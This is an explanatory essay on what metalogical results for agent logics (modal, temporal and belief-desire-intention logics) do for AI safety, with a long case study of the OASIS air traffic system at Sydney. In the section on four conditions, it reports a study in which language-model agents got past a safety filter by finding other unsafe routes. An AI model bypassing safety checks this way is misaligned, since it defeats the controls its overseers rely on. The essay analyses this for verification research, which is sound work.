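# What soundness, completeness and decidability results for agent logics contribute to AI safety

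## What soundness, completeness and decidability guarantee

Agent logics are formal languages for describing what an agent (a person, program or robot) believes, wants, intends, knows or ought to do. They belong to modal logic, which began as the study of "necessarily" and "possibly". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, the name now covers a family of systems with similar rules, including logics of obligation, belief, knowledge and time. Logicians have proved soundness, completeness or decidability for many of these systems, and they often present the results as groundwork for safe artificial agents.

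Soundness, completeness and decidability are metalogical guarantees, meaning theorems about a logic as a whole rather than about any particular robot or language model. Whether such a theorem has ever changed what a deployed learned system did (one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or from trial and error) is therefore a separate, factual question. Answering it requires knowing what each theorem establishes and what else must hold before anyone is safer.

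### A logic and its models

A logic consists of a language of formulas, a class of models in which those formulas are true or false, and proof rules that derive new formulas from old ones using only their syntactic form. A simple example, a delivery robot at the entrance to a corridor, shows how these parts fit together.

Let *clear* stand for "the corridor is clear" and B *clear* for "the robot believes that the corridor is clear". The model has two possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. In world 1 a person is standing in the corridor, so *clear* is false. In world 2 the corridor is empty, so *clear* is true. An arrow runs from one world to another if the robot, when in the first, treats the second as possible. Suppose dirt covers the camera, so the robot registers an empty corridor whatever is there. Then one arrow runs from world 1 to world 2, another runs from world 2 to itself,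 and no arrow leads to world 1.

Bφ is true at a world if φ (any formula) is true at every world that its arrows reach. At world 1, B *clear* is true and *clear* is false, so the robot has a false belief. Here "belief" refers only to this pattern of arrows, not to a psychological state. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives an example with the same structure. A father refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, so he "knows" that his son is drug-free even though the son does take drugs.

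The other operators differ only in what the arrows mean. For desire (D), they lead to the worlds that satisfy the agent's wishes; for intention (I), to the worlds in which the agent does what it has committed to; and for obligation (O), to the worlds in which everyone does as they ought. For knowledge (K), they lead to all the worlds consistent with the agent's information, which always include the actual world. BDI logics combine B, D and I, usually with time. Logics of knowledge are called epistemic, those of belief doxastic and those of obligation deontic. Each adds its own axioms to a common core.

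That core, a system called K after Saul Kripke (and not to be confused with the knowledge operator), is small. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and the distribution axiom, (Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → Bψ. Its rules let a reasoner pass from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and from a proved φ to Bφ. Suppose we want to prove that a robot which believes the corridor clear and dry believes it clear:

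1. (*clear* ∧ *dry*) → *clear* is a tautology.
2. B((*clear* ∧ *dry*) → *clear*) follows by the rule for proved formulas.
3. The distribution axiom, together with step 2, yields B(*clear* ∧ *dry*) → B *clear*.

A proof system lets us derive formulas without examining the worlds or arrows of a model. This is its appeal, but it is also why we need a theorem to connect the proof system to the models.

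### What would go wrong without each guarantee

A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class. A proof system is *sound* for the class if every formula it derives is valid there. If a designer added the axiom Bφ → φ, meaning that whatever the robot believes is true, the system would derive *clear* from B *clear*, and a checker built on it would approve driving forward into the person at world 1. The axiom is false at world 1, so the enlarged system would be unsound for any class that includes the corridor model.

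The axiom Kφ → φ, which says that whatever an agent knows is true, is sound for the narrower class of models in which every world has an arrow to itself. Fagin and colleagues prove that the system containing it is also complete for that class. Soundness is therefore always relative to a class of models, and no soundness theorem settles whether a robot with a dirty camera belongs to the class. Many philosophers take the axiom to mark the difference between knowledge and belief. Deontic logicians reject the corresponding axiom Oφ → φ because what ought to be the case often is not.

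Conversely, a system is *complete* for a class if it derives every formula valid in that class. Without the distribution axiom, K could not derive the conclusion of the three-step proof above, even though that conclusion is true in every model. A checker that requires a proof before letting the robot move would then keep it still unnecessarily. Unsoundness is far worse for safety than these missed guarantees because it leads to false ones.

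Many proofs for agent logics follow the completeness proof for K, which constructs a single model whose worlds are sets of formulas. Each set is consistent and as large as it can be while remaining so, and the arrows between worlds are arranged so that a formula is true at a world exactly when it is a member of that set. If φ has no proof, its negation is consistent and so belongs to some set, and φ is false at that world. Every unprovable formula therefore has a counterexample, and the proof of this uses no facts about any actual agent.

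A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts and correctly reports whether a formula is valid. Completeness alone does not guarantee this. A program could list proofs until it found one for the formula, but if the formula were not valid, it would run forever, and a robot at the corridor could not tell whether the formula was invalid or its proof had not been found yet. For K, Fagin and colleagues show that if a formula of length n is true at a world in some model, it is true at a world in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. An algorithm can therefore test whether a formula is valid by checking its negation in every model up to that size. If the negation has ten symbols, that means models with up to 1,024 worlds, and with 1,024 worlds the arrows for a single agent can form 2 to the power 1,048,576 different patterns. The search always halts, but it can take too long to be practical.

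*Computational complexity* measures how the time or memory that a problem needs grows with the size of the input, normally in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this growth with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 different salads, and a diner who could judge one per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a polynomial in the input size. These problems form the class P. NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, PSPACE those that need only polynomial memory, and EXPTIME those solvable in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

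Some algorithms are faster than the brute-force search above, but there are limits to how fast they can be. Testing whether a formula can be true is NP-complete for one agent's beliefs, PSPACE-complete for two or more agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs, and EXPTIME-complete when the logic also has an operator for common knowledge. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the EXPTIME-complete problem. Fagin and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a theorem prover for these logics to answer quickly on all inputs. Even if a logic is decidable, a checker for it may be too slow to use when a decision has to be made, though typical inputs may be easier than the worst cases.

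### Time, runs and safety properties

Most rules about conduct concern sequences of events, and the standard language for these is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer science in 1977. LTL treats a run of a system as a sequence of states. Gφ ("always φ") means that φ holds now and at every later state. Xφ means that φ holds at the next state. φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or at some later state, and that φ holds from now until then. Fφ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* U φ.

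The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives an example from message passing: G(*Sent* → (¬*MarkedSent* U *AckReturned*)). This means that whenever someone sends a message, an acknowledgement eventually comes back, and the message is not marked "sent" before then. The entry also gives a short list of axioms for linear temporal logic (LTL), which is complete and decidable.

The formula about messages combines two kinds of requirement, which Alpern and Schneider defined precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a *safety property* if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation in the set. For example, "no mark before the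 acknowledgement" is a safety property, and "an acknowledgement eventually comes" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

For the robot, the obvious safety property is G¬(*moving* ∧ *blocked*), "never move while the corridor is blocked". In an example log with four entries, the robot moves through a clear corridor at moments 1 and 2, is still moving at moment 3 when the corridor is blocked, and stands still in front of the obstruction at moment 4. The log violates the property at moment 3, whatever happens later.

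### Validity, model checking and trace checking

With LTL in hand it is possible to separate three computing problems which discussions of "verified" agents often run together.

The *validity* problem is to determine, given only a formula, whether it is true in every model. An agent that stores its information as a formula φ must test whether φ → ψ is valid to determine whether ψ follows. An engineer must do the same kind of test to check whether one rule implies another. Engineers can also test for validity to catch contradictory rules before deployment, since rules contradict each other exactly when the negation of their conjunction is valid. Soundness, completeness and decidability, as defined above, are all guarantees about the validity problem.

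*Model checking* determines whether a formula is true in one given model. It uses no proof rules, so completeness is irrelevant to it. An algorithm only has to apply the truth rules, starting with the smallest parts of the formula. For the logics of knowledge and belief, this takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, which is very little for the corridor (two worlds, two arrows). Validity for the same logics ranges from NP-hard to EXPTIME-complete. As Fagin and colleagues point out, the speed of model checking depends on the algorithm being able to look up whether a basic statement is true at a world. If the worlds are chess positions and the statement is "white can win from here", the lookup is itself a hard problem. A similar difficulty arises for *clear* if its value has to come from a camera and an image classifier.

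*Trace checking* (also called path checking) tests whether one recorded run satisfies a formula. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, describe the usual method, which works backwards from the last state and updates the truth value of each part of the formula at each step. This takes time at most quadratic in the combined size of the formula and run. They also proved that the work can be split efficiently among many processors. A lower bound on the complexity has been harder to find, and *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013) still listed the exact complexity as open.

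| Problem | Input | Complexity for LTL | What a correct answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | a formula | PSPACE-complete | a decision procedure, or a sound and complete proof system |
| Model checking | a formula and a finite model | PSPACE-complete | the truth rules and a finite model |
| Trace checking | a formula and a finite run | polynomial time | the truth rules for finite runs |

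The two PSPACE results were already textbook knowledge when Demri and Schnoebelen looked for easier fragments of the logic in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (2002).

A runtime monitor, a program that watches a running system and reports or blocks violations of a specification, solves a problem close to trace checking. It doesn't need a complete set of axioms for LTL, but it has only the beginning of a run to check. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner note that a finite beginning can never confirm an unbounded safety property or refute an unbounded liveness property. The robot may still hit someone after a million log entries without a collision, and a missing acknowledgement may still arrive. Rules with a time limit ("within ten steps") avoid this problem. A monitor that reads only the log detects the collision at moment 3 only once it has happened. To prevent the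 collision, the monitor has to check the command to move before the motors carry it out.

### Why a decidable logic does not make programs decidable

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program obeys an LTL specification, even though LTL is decidable. The decision procedure takes a formula, and the model checker takes a finite model, but a program with unlimited memory need not have a finite model.

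The standard argument applies to the robot. For any program A and any input to it, one can write a controller that keeps the robot still while it simulates A on that input, and drives into the corridor, blocked or not, if the simulation finishes. This controller satisfies "never move while blocked" if and only if A runs forever on that input. An algorithm that could check every controller against this rule could therefore also determine whether any given program halts on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises the result to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether they have such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,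 Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of a description with at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting, and remarks that safety concerns what a system does.

How much this matters for AI is in dispute. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary finished model is aligned. They propose building the guarantee into the architecture, including a requirement that the system always halts. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this guarantees too little. A single fixed finite system is decidable, though the computation may be intractable, but no algorithm covers all finite systems (a consequence of Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem), and a system that rewrites itself may become any of them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*,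 concludes, by contrast, that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker for arbitrary programs, but an engineer deploying a system usually has one controller with fixed weights on one finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita's objection applies only if that controller changes without anyone checking it again. Practical methods give up universality by restricting the programming language, replacing the program with a finite model, or checking single actions as they come. The resulting guarantee then depends partly on an assumption outside the proof.

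"Sound" and "complete" can cause confusion because writers on verification also apply them to tools. A tool is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system and complete if it certifies every safe one. Gumbau Mezquita's "Soundness-Completeness-Tractability Trilemma" is about verifiers in this sense. A sound and complete logic does not provide a sound and complete program verifier, and LTL is the standard example.

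### Four conditions between a theorem and safe conduct

Suppose the logic is sound, complete and decidable, and a tool reports that the robot satisfies its specification. The person in the corridor can rely on that report only if four further conditions hold.

*The tool must implement the logic correctly.* The theorem is about the logic as defined on paper, so it can't reveal errors in the code that produces the verdict. Such errors are easy to make with finite runs. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner distinguish a strong "next", which is false at the last state because no next state exists, from a weak "next", which is true there. The corridor is blocked at the last entry of the four-entry log, so the log passes G(*blocked* → X¬*moving*), "if blocked, be still at the next moment", with the weak operator and fails it with the strong one. A programmer who confuses the two operators gets the opposite verdict.

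*The formula must express what its author meant.* With the weak operator, that same rule accepts the log in which the robot was moving in a blocked corridor at moment 3, because it requires the robot to be still one moment too late. A correct proof does not reveal a one-symbol error like this, and errors are the norm when language models do the formalising. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from English into a formal planning language kept the meaning. Most such translations are well formed, which makes the errors harder to notice. These figures come from one benchmark and a planning language, so they should not be read as an error rate for LTL.

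*The model must match the system.* If the model has the robot stop within one step, but the real robot needs three on a wet floor, the proof does not apply to the real robot. The dirty camera creates the same kind of mismatch, because the checker's *clear* no longer matches the actual state of the corridor. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of the whole process for language-model agents. Soundness does not prevent this problem, because it guarantees truth in the intended models but does not establish which of them, if any, the robot resembles.

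*The system must not be able to bypass the check.* A check on the drive motors does not restrict the robot's arm. The evidence that this matters in practice comes from one study, summarised by Dantas and colleagues, of language-model agents handling customer transactions. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding has not yet been replicated, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims at the lowest level of certainty. Still, the behaviour needs no special explanation, because a learned system that pursues a task will tend to use any route that remains open, whether or not the rule's author thought of it.

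The four conditions are independent. Only the first is mainly a matter of logic and programming, while the other three depend on facts about intentions, machinery and surroundings.

### When a result has constrained a system

A theorem can be true, widely cited and even built into a tool without changing what any machine does. A result *constrained* a deployed learned system if, because of the result, an action was blocked that would otherwise have gone ahead, or a design was changed that would otherwise have stayed the same. A deployed system works for real users or in real surroundings, so simulations and laboratory demonstrations do not qualify, even if they show what could work.

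A result can constrain a system in three ways. It *guides design* when engineers choose or alter a system because of it before the system runs. It *diagnoses faults* when analysis with the logic exposes an error in an existing system or protocol, though this constrains the system only if somebody then repairs the error. It *enforces rules* when a component that depends on it stops or replaces an action while the system operates. Enforcement leaves the clearest evidence, since one can point to the blocked action. People can easily claim afterwards that a result influenced a design, but confirming this requires some record that the engineers would otherwise have built something else.

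A safety gain should also be credited to the guarantee that produced it. If a monitor stops the robot at the corridor by evaluating G¬(*moving* ∧ *blocked*) on its next command, the stop depends on the truth rules, a correct program and the monitor's position between controller and motors, but not on the completeness of LTL. Completeness could contribute in another way. Suppose an engineer asks a decision procedure whether a set of rules implies that the robot never moves while blocked, and the answer is no. Because the procedure is correct for every formula, the answer means that a counterexample exists, not just that the procedure failed to find a proof. If the engineer then changes the rules on a robot in service, and its learned controller has to stop where it would have driven on, a metalogical guarantee has constrained a deployed learned system.

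## Belief, desire and intention logics and the Sydney air traffic system

Work on belief, desire and intention (BDI) logics is a natural place to look for a case where an engineer tested an agent's rules with a decision procedure and changed the agent because of the result. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the best-known of these logics at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, which also built an air traffic system for Sydney airport. They wrote about the logic and the system together.

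The logic builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of human planning, which holds that an intention is more than a desire because a person who has formed one normally stops reconsidering it. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring. The traveller chooses the weekend, train and hotel over the following months, and keeps the intention until making the trip, learning that it is impossible, or abandoning some larger purpose that it served. People need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate.

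Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), argued that machines in changing surroundings need intentions too. A program that recalculates its whole plan every time the wind changes may not finish before the next change, while one that never recalculates will keep following a plan that no longer works.

### Trees of possible futures

A world in the corridor model was a single state of affairs, but in Rao and Georgeff's logic it is a tree of moments that branches forward in time, and each path through the tree is one complete future. *Optional* ψ is true at a moment if ψ holds on at least one path from there, and *inevitable* ψ is true if ψ holds on all of them. Adding these two operators to LTL gives a temporal logic called CTL*. Three sets of arrows represent the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and each arrow leads from a moment in one tree to the same moment in another.

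An example from the Sydney project shows what the arrows are for. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes aircraft N, arriving from the north, which would land at 01:02 if left alone but has a slot at 01:03. N can lose the minute by descending at 280 knots instead of 300, or by flying 7.5 nautical miles further. A holding pattern would not work because it normally takes at least four minutes.

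In Rao and Georgeff's treatment of such a case, each possible wind speed gives one belief-accessible tree, whose branches are the things N could do: carry on, slow down, take the longer path or hold. Deleting the branches that miss 01:03 gives the desire-accessible trees. Deleting all but the best of the remaining branches, judged by criteria such as fuel use and aircraft performance, gives the intention-accessible trees. If slowing down is best whatever the wind, every intention-accessible tree contains only that branch, which is what it means for N's agent to intend to slow down.

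The trees differ in what the wind does, which the agent cannot control, and the branches within each tree are the agent's own choices. Rao and Georgeff got this structure by splitting the decision trees of classical decision theory at every point where the outcome depends on chance. They then dropped the probabilities and payoffs, so that an agent either believes a proposition or does not.

Rao and Georgeff adopted the axiom system KD45 for belief. K is the common core of modal logic described earlier. D excludes contradictory beliefs (Bφ → ¬B¬φ). Under axiom 4, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ (Bφ → BBφ). Under axiom 5, an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ (¬Bφ → B¬Bφ). Beliefs can still be false under these axioms. Desires and intentions obey only K and D, so they are consistent and closed under logical consequence. Consistency is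 an idealisation for desires, because Rao and Georgeff allow elsewhere in the same paper that a system may have several objectives it cannot meet together.

### Realism and commitment

Rao and Georgeff doubted that any single set of axioms would suit every agent, so they defined twelve systems by combining the ways in which the three sets of trees can overlap or contain one another. Much of the difference between the systems concerns how far beliefs should limit desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who published one of the first logics of intention in 1990, had required an agent to desire whatever it believes. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) instead proposed *strong realism*, under which an agent that desires to achieve something must believe that achieving it is an option. *Weak realism* requires only that the agent not believe failure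 is inevitable.

According to Meyer and colleagues, strong realism corresponds to the condition that every belief-accessible tree (one the agent considers possible) contains all the paths of some desire-accessible tree. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose N's agent desires *optional* F *landed*. Then every desire-accessible tree has at least one path on which N lands. Since every belief-accessible tree contains all the paths of some desire-accessible tree, it also contains a path on which N lands. The agent therefore believes *optional* F *landed*.

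This small soundness proof, like the larger ones, does not show whether any actual program's desires and beliefs nest in this way.

Further axioms govern when an agent may drop an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops it on ceasing to believe that success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent on ceasing to desire it. The axiom for blind commitment is

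I(*inevitable* F φ) → *inevitable* (I(*inevitable* F φ) U Bφ)

and the axioms for the others add an alternative to Bφ at the end. The U that Meyer and colleagues define for this logic is weaker than the one in LTL, because it is also true if its first part holds forever. An agent could therefore satisfy the axiom by intending to land N until the end of time and never believing that N had landed. Rao and Georgeff close this gap with another axiom, Iφ → *inevitable* F ¬Iφ, under which no agent holds an intention forever.

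Together, the two axioms imply that if a blindly committed agent intends N to land, then on every path it eventually drops the intention, but only after coming to believe that N has landed. This theorem concerns the agent's belief, so an agent misled by a radar display showing a landing that never took place still satisfies it.

### What builders doubted and what logicians proved

In 1995 Rao and Georgeff reported that many system builders saw little practical relevance in BDI logics, because the logics had no complete axiomatisations and nobody could compute with them efficiently. In the same paper, they showed how to get a working program by giving up some of the logic's expressive power.

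Three years later, Rao and Georgeff's *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998) gave sound and complete axiomatisations for a family of BDI logics, along with procedures for testing whether a formula is satisfiable or valid. Rao and Georgeff took the builders' complaint seriously, writing that without such axiomatisations it had not been clear how the formal theories could help anyone build agents.

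The procedures use tableaux, which test whether a formula is satisfiable by systematically trying to build a model of it. They break the formula into parts and abandon any branch that requires a contradiction. Suppose a designer specifies a strongly realist agent that desires *optional* F *landed* and believes *inevitable* G ¬*landed*. Because the agent is strongly realist, its desire requires it to believe that landing is an option. By axiom D, the agent considers at least one tree possible, and in that tree N would have to land on some path and on no path. Every attempt to build the model fails, so no strongly realist agent can meet the specification. If a specification is satisfiable, the tableau produces a model, which the designer can examine as an example of behaviour the specification permits.

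Completeness and decidability could help an engineer run checks of this kind before deployment, but the checks can take a lot of computation. Rao and Georgeff proved that the operators for belief, desire and intention make their decision procedures no more complex in the worst case than those for the underlying temporal logic. That worst case is doubly exponential time for CTL* and exponential time for CTL, a smaller logic in which every temporal operator must directly follow *optional* or *inevitable*. No such procedure can exist for the version of the logic that Meyer and colleagues present, because it contains all of first-order logic, with its statements about "some aircraft" or "every runway", and validity in first-order logic is undecidable.

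In 2000, Klaus Schild translated the basic BDI theory, which is built on CTL*, into the propositional μ-calculus, a standard logic for programs that run in parallel. This showed that BDI logic needed fewer new formal tools than its vocabulary suggests. The μ-calculus has operators for "after every step of type *a*" and can define a property in terms of itself. For example, *inevitable* F *landed* is the smallest property that holds wherever N has landed and wherever every next step leads to a moment with the property. Belief, desire and intention arrows can be treated as further types of step.

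The μ-calculus is strictly more expressive than the BDI logic, but its complexity is no higher than that of CTL. Reasoning in Rao and Georgeff's logic can still take a lot of computation, because translating a CTL* formula into the μ-calculus can lengthen it enormously. The translation did provide what Schild called the first axiomatisation of the full theory, as well as results on model checking. It also suggests that engineers could check BDI formulas with methods developed for ordinary concurrent software, since the intention arrows in the translation have no properties specific to minds.

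Other logicians also gave up some expressiveness to gain properties such as decidability. Schmidt and Tishkovsky, in *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, started from KARO, a rich framework for agents' knowledge, abilities and commitments, and left out its operators for goals and for making choices. The resulting logic is sound, complete and decidable. They call decidability "obviously an important property" for a logic intended for practical use, and they suggest legal contracts and teamwork as applications. Their worked example, a student who knows that he must perform any task the teacher gives him, illustrates the notation and does not involve a running system.

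### Sequencing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) was meant to help Sydney's Flow Director, the controller who decides the order in which aircraft land. According to Ljungberg and Lucas, the Flow Director estimates when each arriving aircraft could land, usually fixes its landing time about 20 minutes before touchdown, and then asks pilots to change speed, change path or hold. In good weather, up to 60 aircraft an hour landed on two intersecting runways, but other runway combinations could reduce this to 12. Other controllers were responsible for keeping the aircraft safely apart.

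The system had one agent for each approaching aircraft and five global agents, which coordinated the work, computed the landing order, modelled the wind, checked trajectories and communicated with the Flow Director. By 1992 it could handle a realistic simulated peak at Sydney of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995, according to Rao and Georgeff, it ran as many as 70 or 80 agents at once.

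In one example, two aircraft from the south, S1 and S2, would land at 01:01 and 01:03 if left alone, and aircraft N would land between them at 01:02. The runway needs three minutes between landings, so the sequencer, the agent that computes the landing order, brings S1 forward to 01:00 and assigns 01:03 to N and 01:06 to S2. The total delay is four minutes, compared with six if S1 had stayed at 01:01. N's agent then works out the two ways to delay N by a minute, and the Flow Director picks one. When N passes a radio beacon a minute late, its agent restores the speed to 300 knots so that N can still land at 01:03. If that had not been enough, the agent would have requested a later slot, and S2 would have had to move as well.

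The sequencer used a search algorithm that could be interrupted at any time. It returned the best order found so far, with any unplaced aircraft at the end, first come, first served. Rao and Georgeff explain that the sequencer kept to an order single-mindedly, giving it up only when it believed that all the aircraft had landed or no longer believed that the next aircraft could make its slot. They point out that classical decision theory would require a new calculation after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

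This is the clearest sign of the theory of intention in the system, and it may well have improved OASIS. But the idea comes from Bratman, and a programmer can write the rule as two tests in a loop. Neither the idea nor its implementation depends on the logic having a complete set of axioms.

The trajectory checker had the most explicit safety task of any component. It tested whether an instruction proposed by OASIS would bring aircraft closer together than the law allowed. Ljungberg and Lucas don't describe how it worked, but testing particular proposed trajectories is much closer to checking a run than to proving a formula valid.

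### Why no theorem prover ran inside it

Rao and Georgeff considered building agents around a theorem prover for the logic but rejected the idea because there is no guaranteed limit on how long such an agent would reason before acting. An agent that cannot react in time is useless in a changing environment. They thought a theorem prover could still be used offline to reason about an agent's behaviour before it ran.

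Rao and Georgeff described an ideal agent that follows the theory faithfully. In each cycle it reads a queue of events, generates options, chooses among them, updates its intentions and carries out any action that is due. Then it collects new events and drops whatever it has achieved or now finds impossible. But the ideal agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are closed under logical consequence, and they acknowledge that the proof procedures this requires are not computable.

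The later decidability results would not have made this design workable, because a procedure that always halts can still take far longer than the 20 minutes or so that the Flow Director has. At a billion steps per second, a procedure that takes 2⁵⁰ steps runs for 13 days.

The working agents ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky had described in 1986, five years before the BDI logic. Its successor was dMARS. Rao and Georgeff present a simplified version of PRS as the practical counterpart of the ideal agent, with three main changes.

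Beliefs became ground literals, each of which is one basic statement about named things or its negation. For instance, the database records the position of an aircraft called CAW as (position CAW -33.945 151.172). It has no disjunctions or implications, so it cannot hold "CAW is holding or has diverted" or "if the wind turns, CAW will be late".

Plans written in advance by a person replaced the agents' reasoning about how to achieve goals. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. The aircraft agents' plans listed only the most fuel-efficient ways of meeting a landing time, although many others existed.

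The interpreter represents intentions as stacks of plans. When the agent adopts a plan, the interpreter puts it on a stack, adds the plans for its subgoals on top, and runs them much as an ordinary program runs its subroutines.

After these changes, the theorems about the logic have very little bearing on the running program. The interpreter checks whether an agent believes that CAW is at a given position by searching a list. The list is finite, so the search is certain to end without any need for a decidability theorem. Axioms 4 and 5 have no role because the list contains no beliefs about beliefs. The beliefs are consistent as long as the list never contains both a statement and its negation.

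Rao (1996) wrote that a large gap remained between theory and practice, mainly because theorem proving and model checking in such expressive logics were so complex. Implemented systems had therefore tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures and not as modal operators. To narrow this gap, he worked from the program towards the logic. He defined a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), as an abstraction of PRS, and gave exact rules for how each step of a program changes the agent's state. Researchers can then use the rules by which an agent actually runs to prove its properties.

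The practical benefits that Rao and Georgeff report also came from the data structures. In an air-combat simulator, engineers replaced Fortran rules for pilots' reasoning with plans, and this more convenient notation cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.

### From trial to shelf

*Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (Australian Aviation, August 1991) reported that the system was intended first for Sydney's air traffic control and that questions had been asked about it in the federal parliament. By the time of Rao and Georgeff's paper, OASIS was receiving live radar data in a parallel evaluation at the airport. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, an undated description apparently by the developers, records that the prototype completed operational tests there in April 1995 and that a commercial version for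 any airport, called HORIZON, was due in late 1997. The institute closed in 1999.

OASIS probably never entered regular service, although the evidence is indirect. After several aircraft came too close together near Sydney in 1998, the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Systemic Investigation into Factors Underlying Air Safety Occurrences in Sydney Terminal Area* (1998) listed the significant changes that the airport's approach controllers had faced since July 1994. The list includes runways, procedures and a new control tower, but not OASIS. This is weak evidence, because an advisory tool could have been left out even if it was in use. FlightGlobal later reported that the airport was sequencing arrivals with a scheduling tool called Maestro. In 1992, Ljungberg and Lucas had compared OASIS with a French system of that name, which they described as conventional software written in the programming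 language Ada.

Even if OASIS did see some service, it would not be a case of a metalogical guarantee constraining a deployed learned system. The metalogical results probably came too late to influence its basic design. The system was running in simulation in August 1992, whereas the institute's technical note on decision procedures dates from 1995 and the published proofs from 1998. The part of OASIS closest to learning was its wind model, which used the observed progress of aircraft to improve later predictions, and no theorem about belief or intention governed its estimates. OASIS also only gave advice, which Flow Directors could override with their own instructions.

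Rao and Georgeff wrote that their applications rely on the theoretical foundations. Their claim is fair for the concepts, since the single-minded sequencer is hard to explain without them.

### Finding beliefs in a program

Turning the attitudes into data structures complicates the offline use of the logic that Rao and Georgeff recommended. The logic's theorems are about agents with arrows between trees, but a running copy of OASIS has a database, goals and stacks. There is no rule for determining which trees are belief-accessible for a given database. Rao and Georgeff remark that the stacks efficiently capture the paths of the intention-accessible worlds, but they do not prove it in that paper. Without such a proof, a property derived from the axioms may be false of the program. Critics call a semantics with this defect ungrounded. The standard remedy for knowledge is to define what a component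 knows by its local state, but the right definition is less obvious for desires and intentions.

Better algorithms for the original semantics do not remove the difficulty. La Torre and Parlato study model checking for CTL* with belief, desire and intention operators. Their finite models contain one transition system for each world and finite-state descriptions of the three sets of arrows. Somebody still has to supply those arrows, which a program like OASIS does not contain.

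One way around the problem is to run the specification itself. Fisher and Ghidini (2008), in *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents*, define the execution of a formula as the construction of a model for it. In their example, a car that is not moving must start its engine, the engine then either starts or fails, a failure is permanent and prevents movement, and starting the engine commits the car to moving eventually. The interpreter first tries the branch in which the engine fails. The car can never move in that branch, so the interpreter backtracks and takes the other one. Once the car has announced "here we go!" to other agents, the interpreter can no longer backtrack past that point. An air traffic system would likewise be unable to backtrack past an instruction to a pilot.

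Reasoning about beliefs makes such execution slow, so Fisher and Ghidini limit how deeply an agent may reason about its own beliefs. The interpreter treats every belief beyond the chosen depth as false. This makes the program practical, but the agent's beliefs no longer fully follow the KD45 axioms. Under KD45, an agent that believes it is lucky also believes that it believes that it believes so, but an agent limited to two levels lacks this last belief. Rao and Georgeff had considered an earlier system of Fisher's too slow for surroundings that change as fast as the program can calculate.

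Rafael Bordini, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others responded differently, keeping the ordinary agent program and changing the meaning of the operators. "The agent believes φ" is true exactly when φ follows from the program's belief database, and "the agent intends φ" is true when φ is among the goals the agent is currently pursuing. A model checker then explores the states the program can reach and evaluates these formulas in each. Because the formulas describe the program's own data, there is no need to determine which trees are accessible.

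One of the plans that Ljungberg and Lucas print shows what such a check could find. Whenever an aircraft reaches a checkpoint, the plan subtracts the estimated time from the actual time. If the difference exceeds a limit, it calls for a new plan. Otherwise it stops. Suppose the limit is half a minute, and the required property is that whenever an agent believes its aircraft has reached a checkpoint more than half a minute off schedule, the agent eventually adopts the goal of constructing a new plan.

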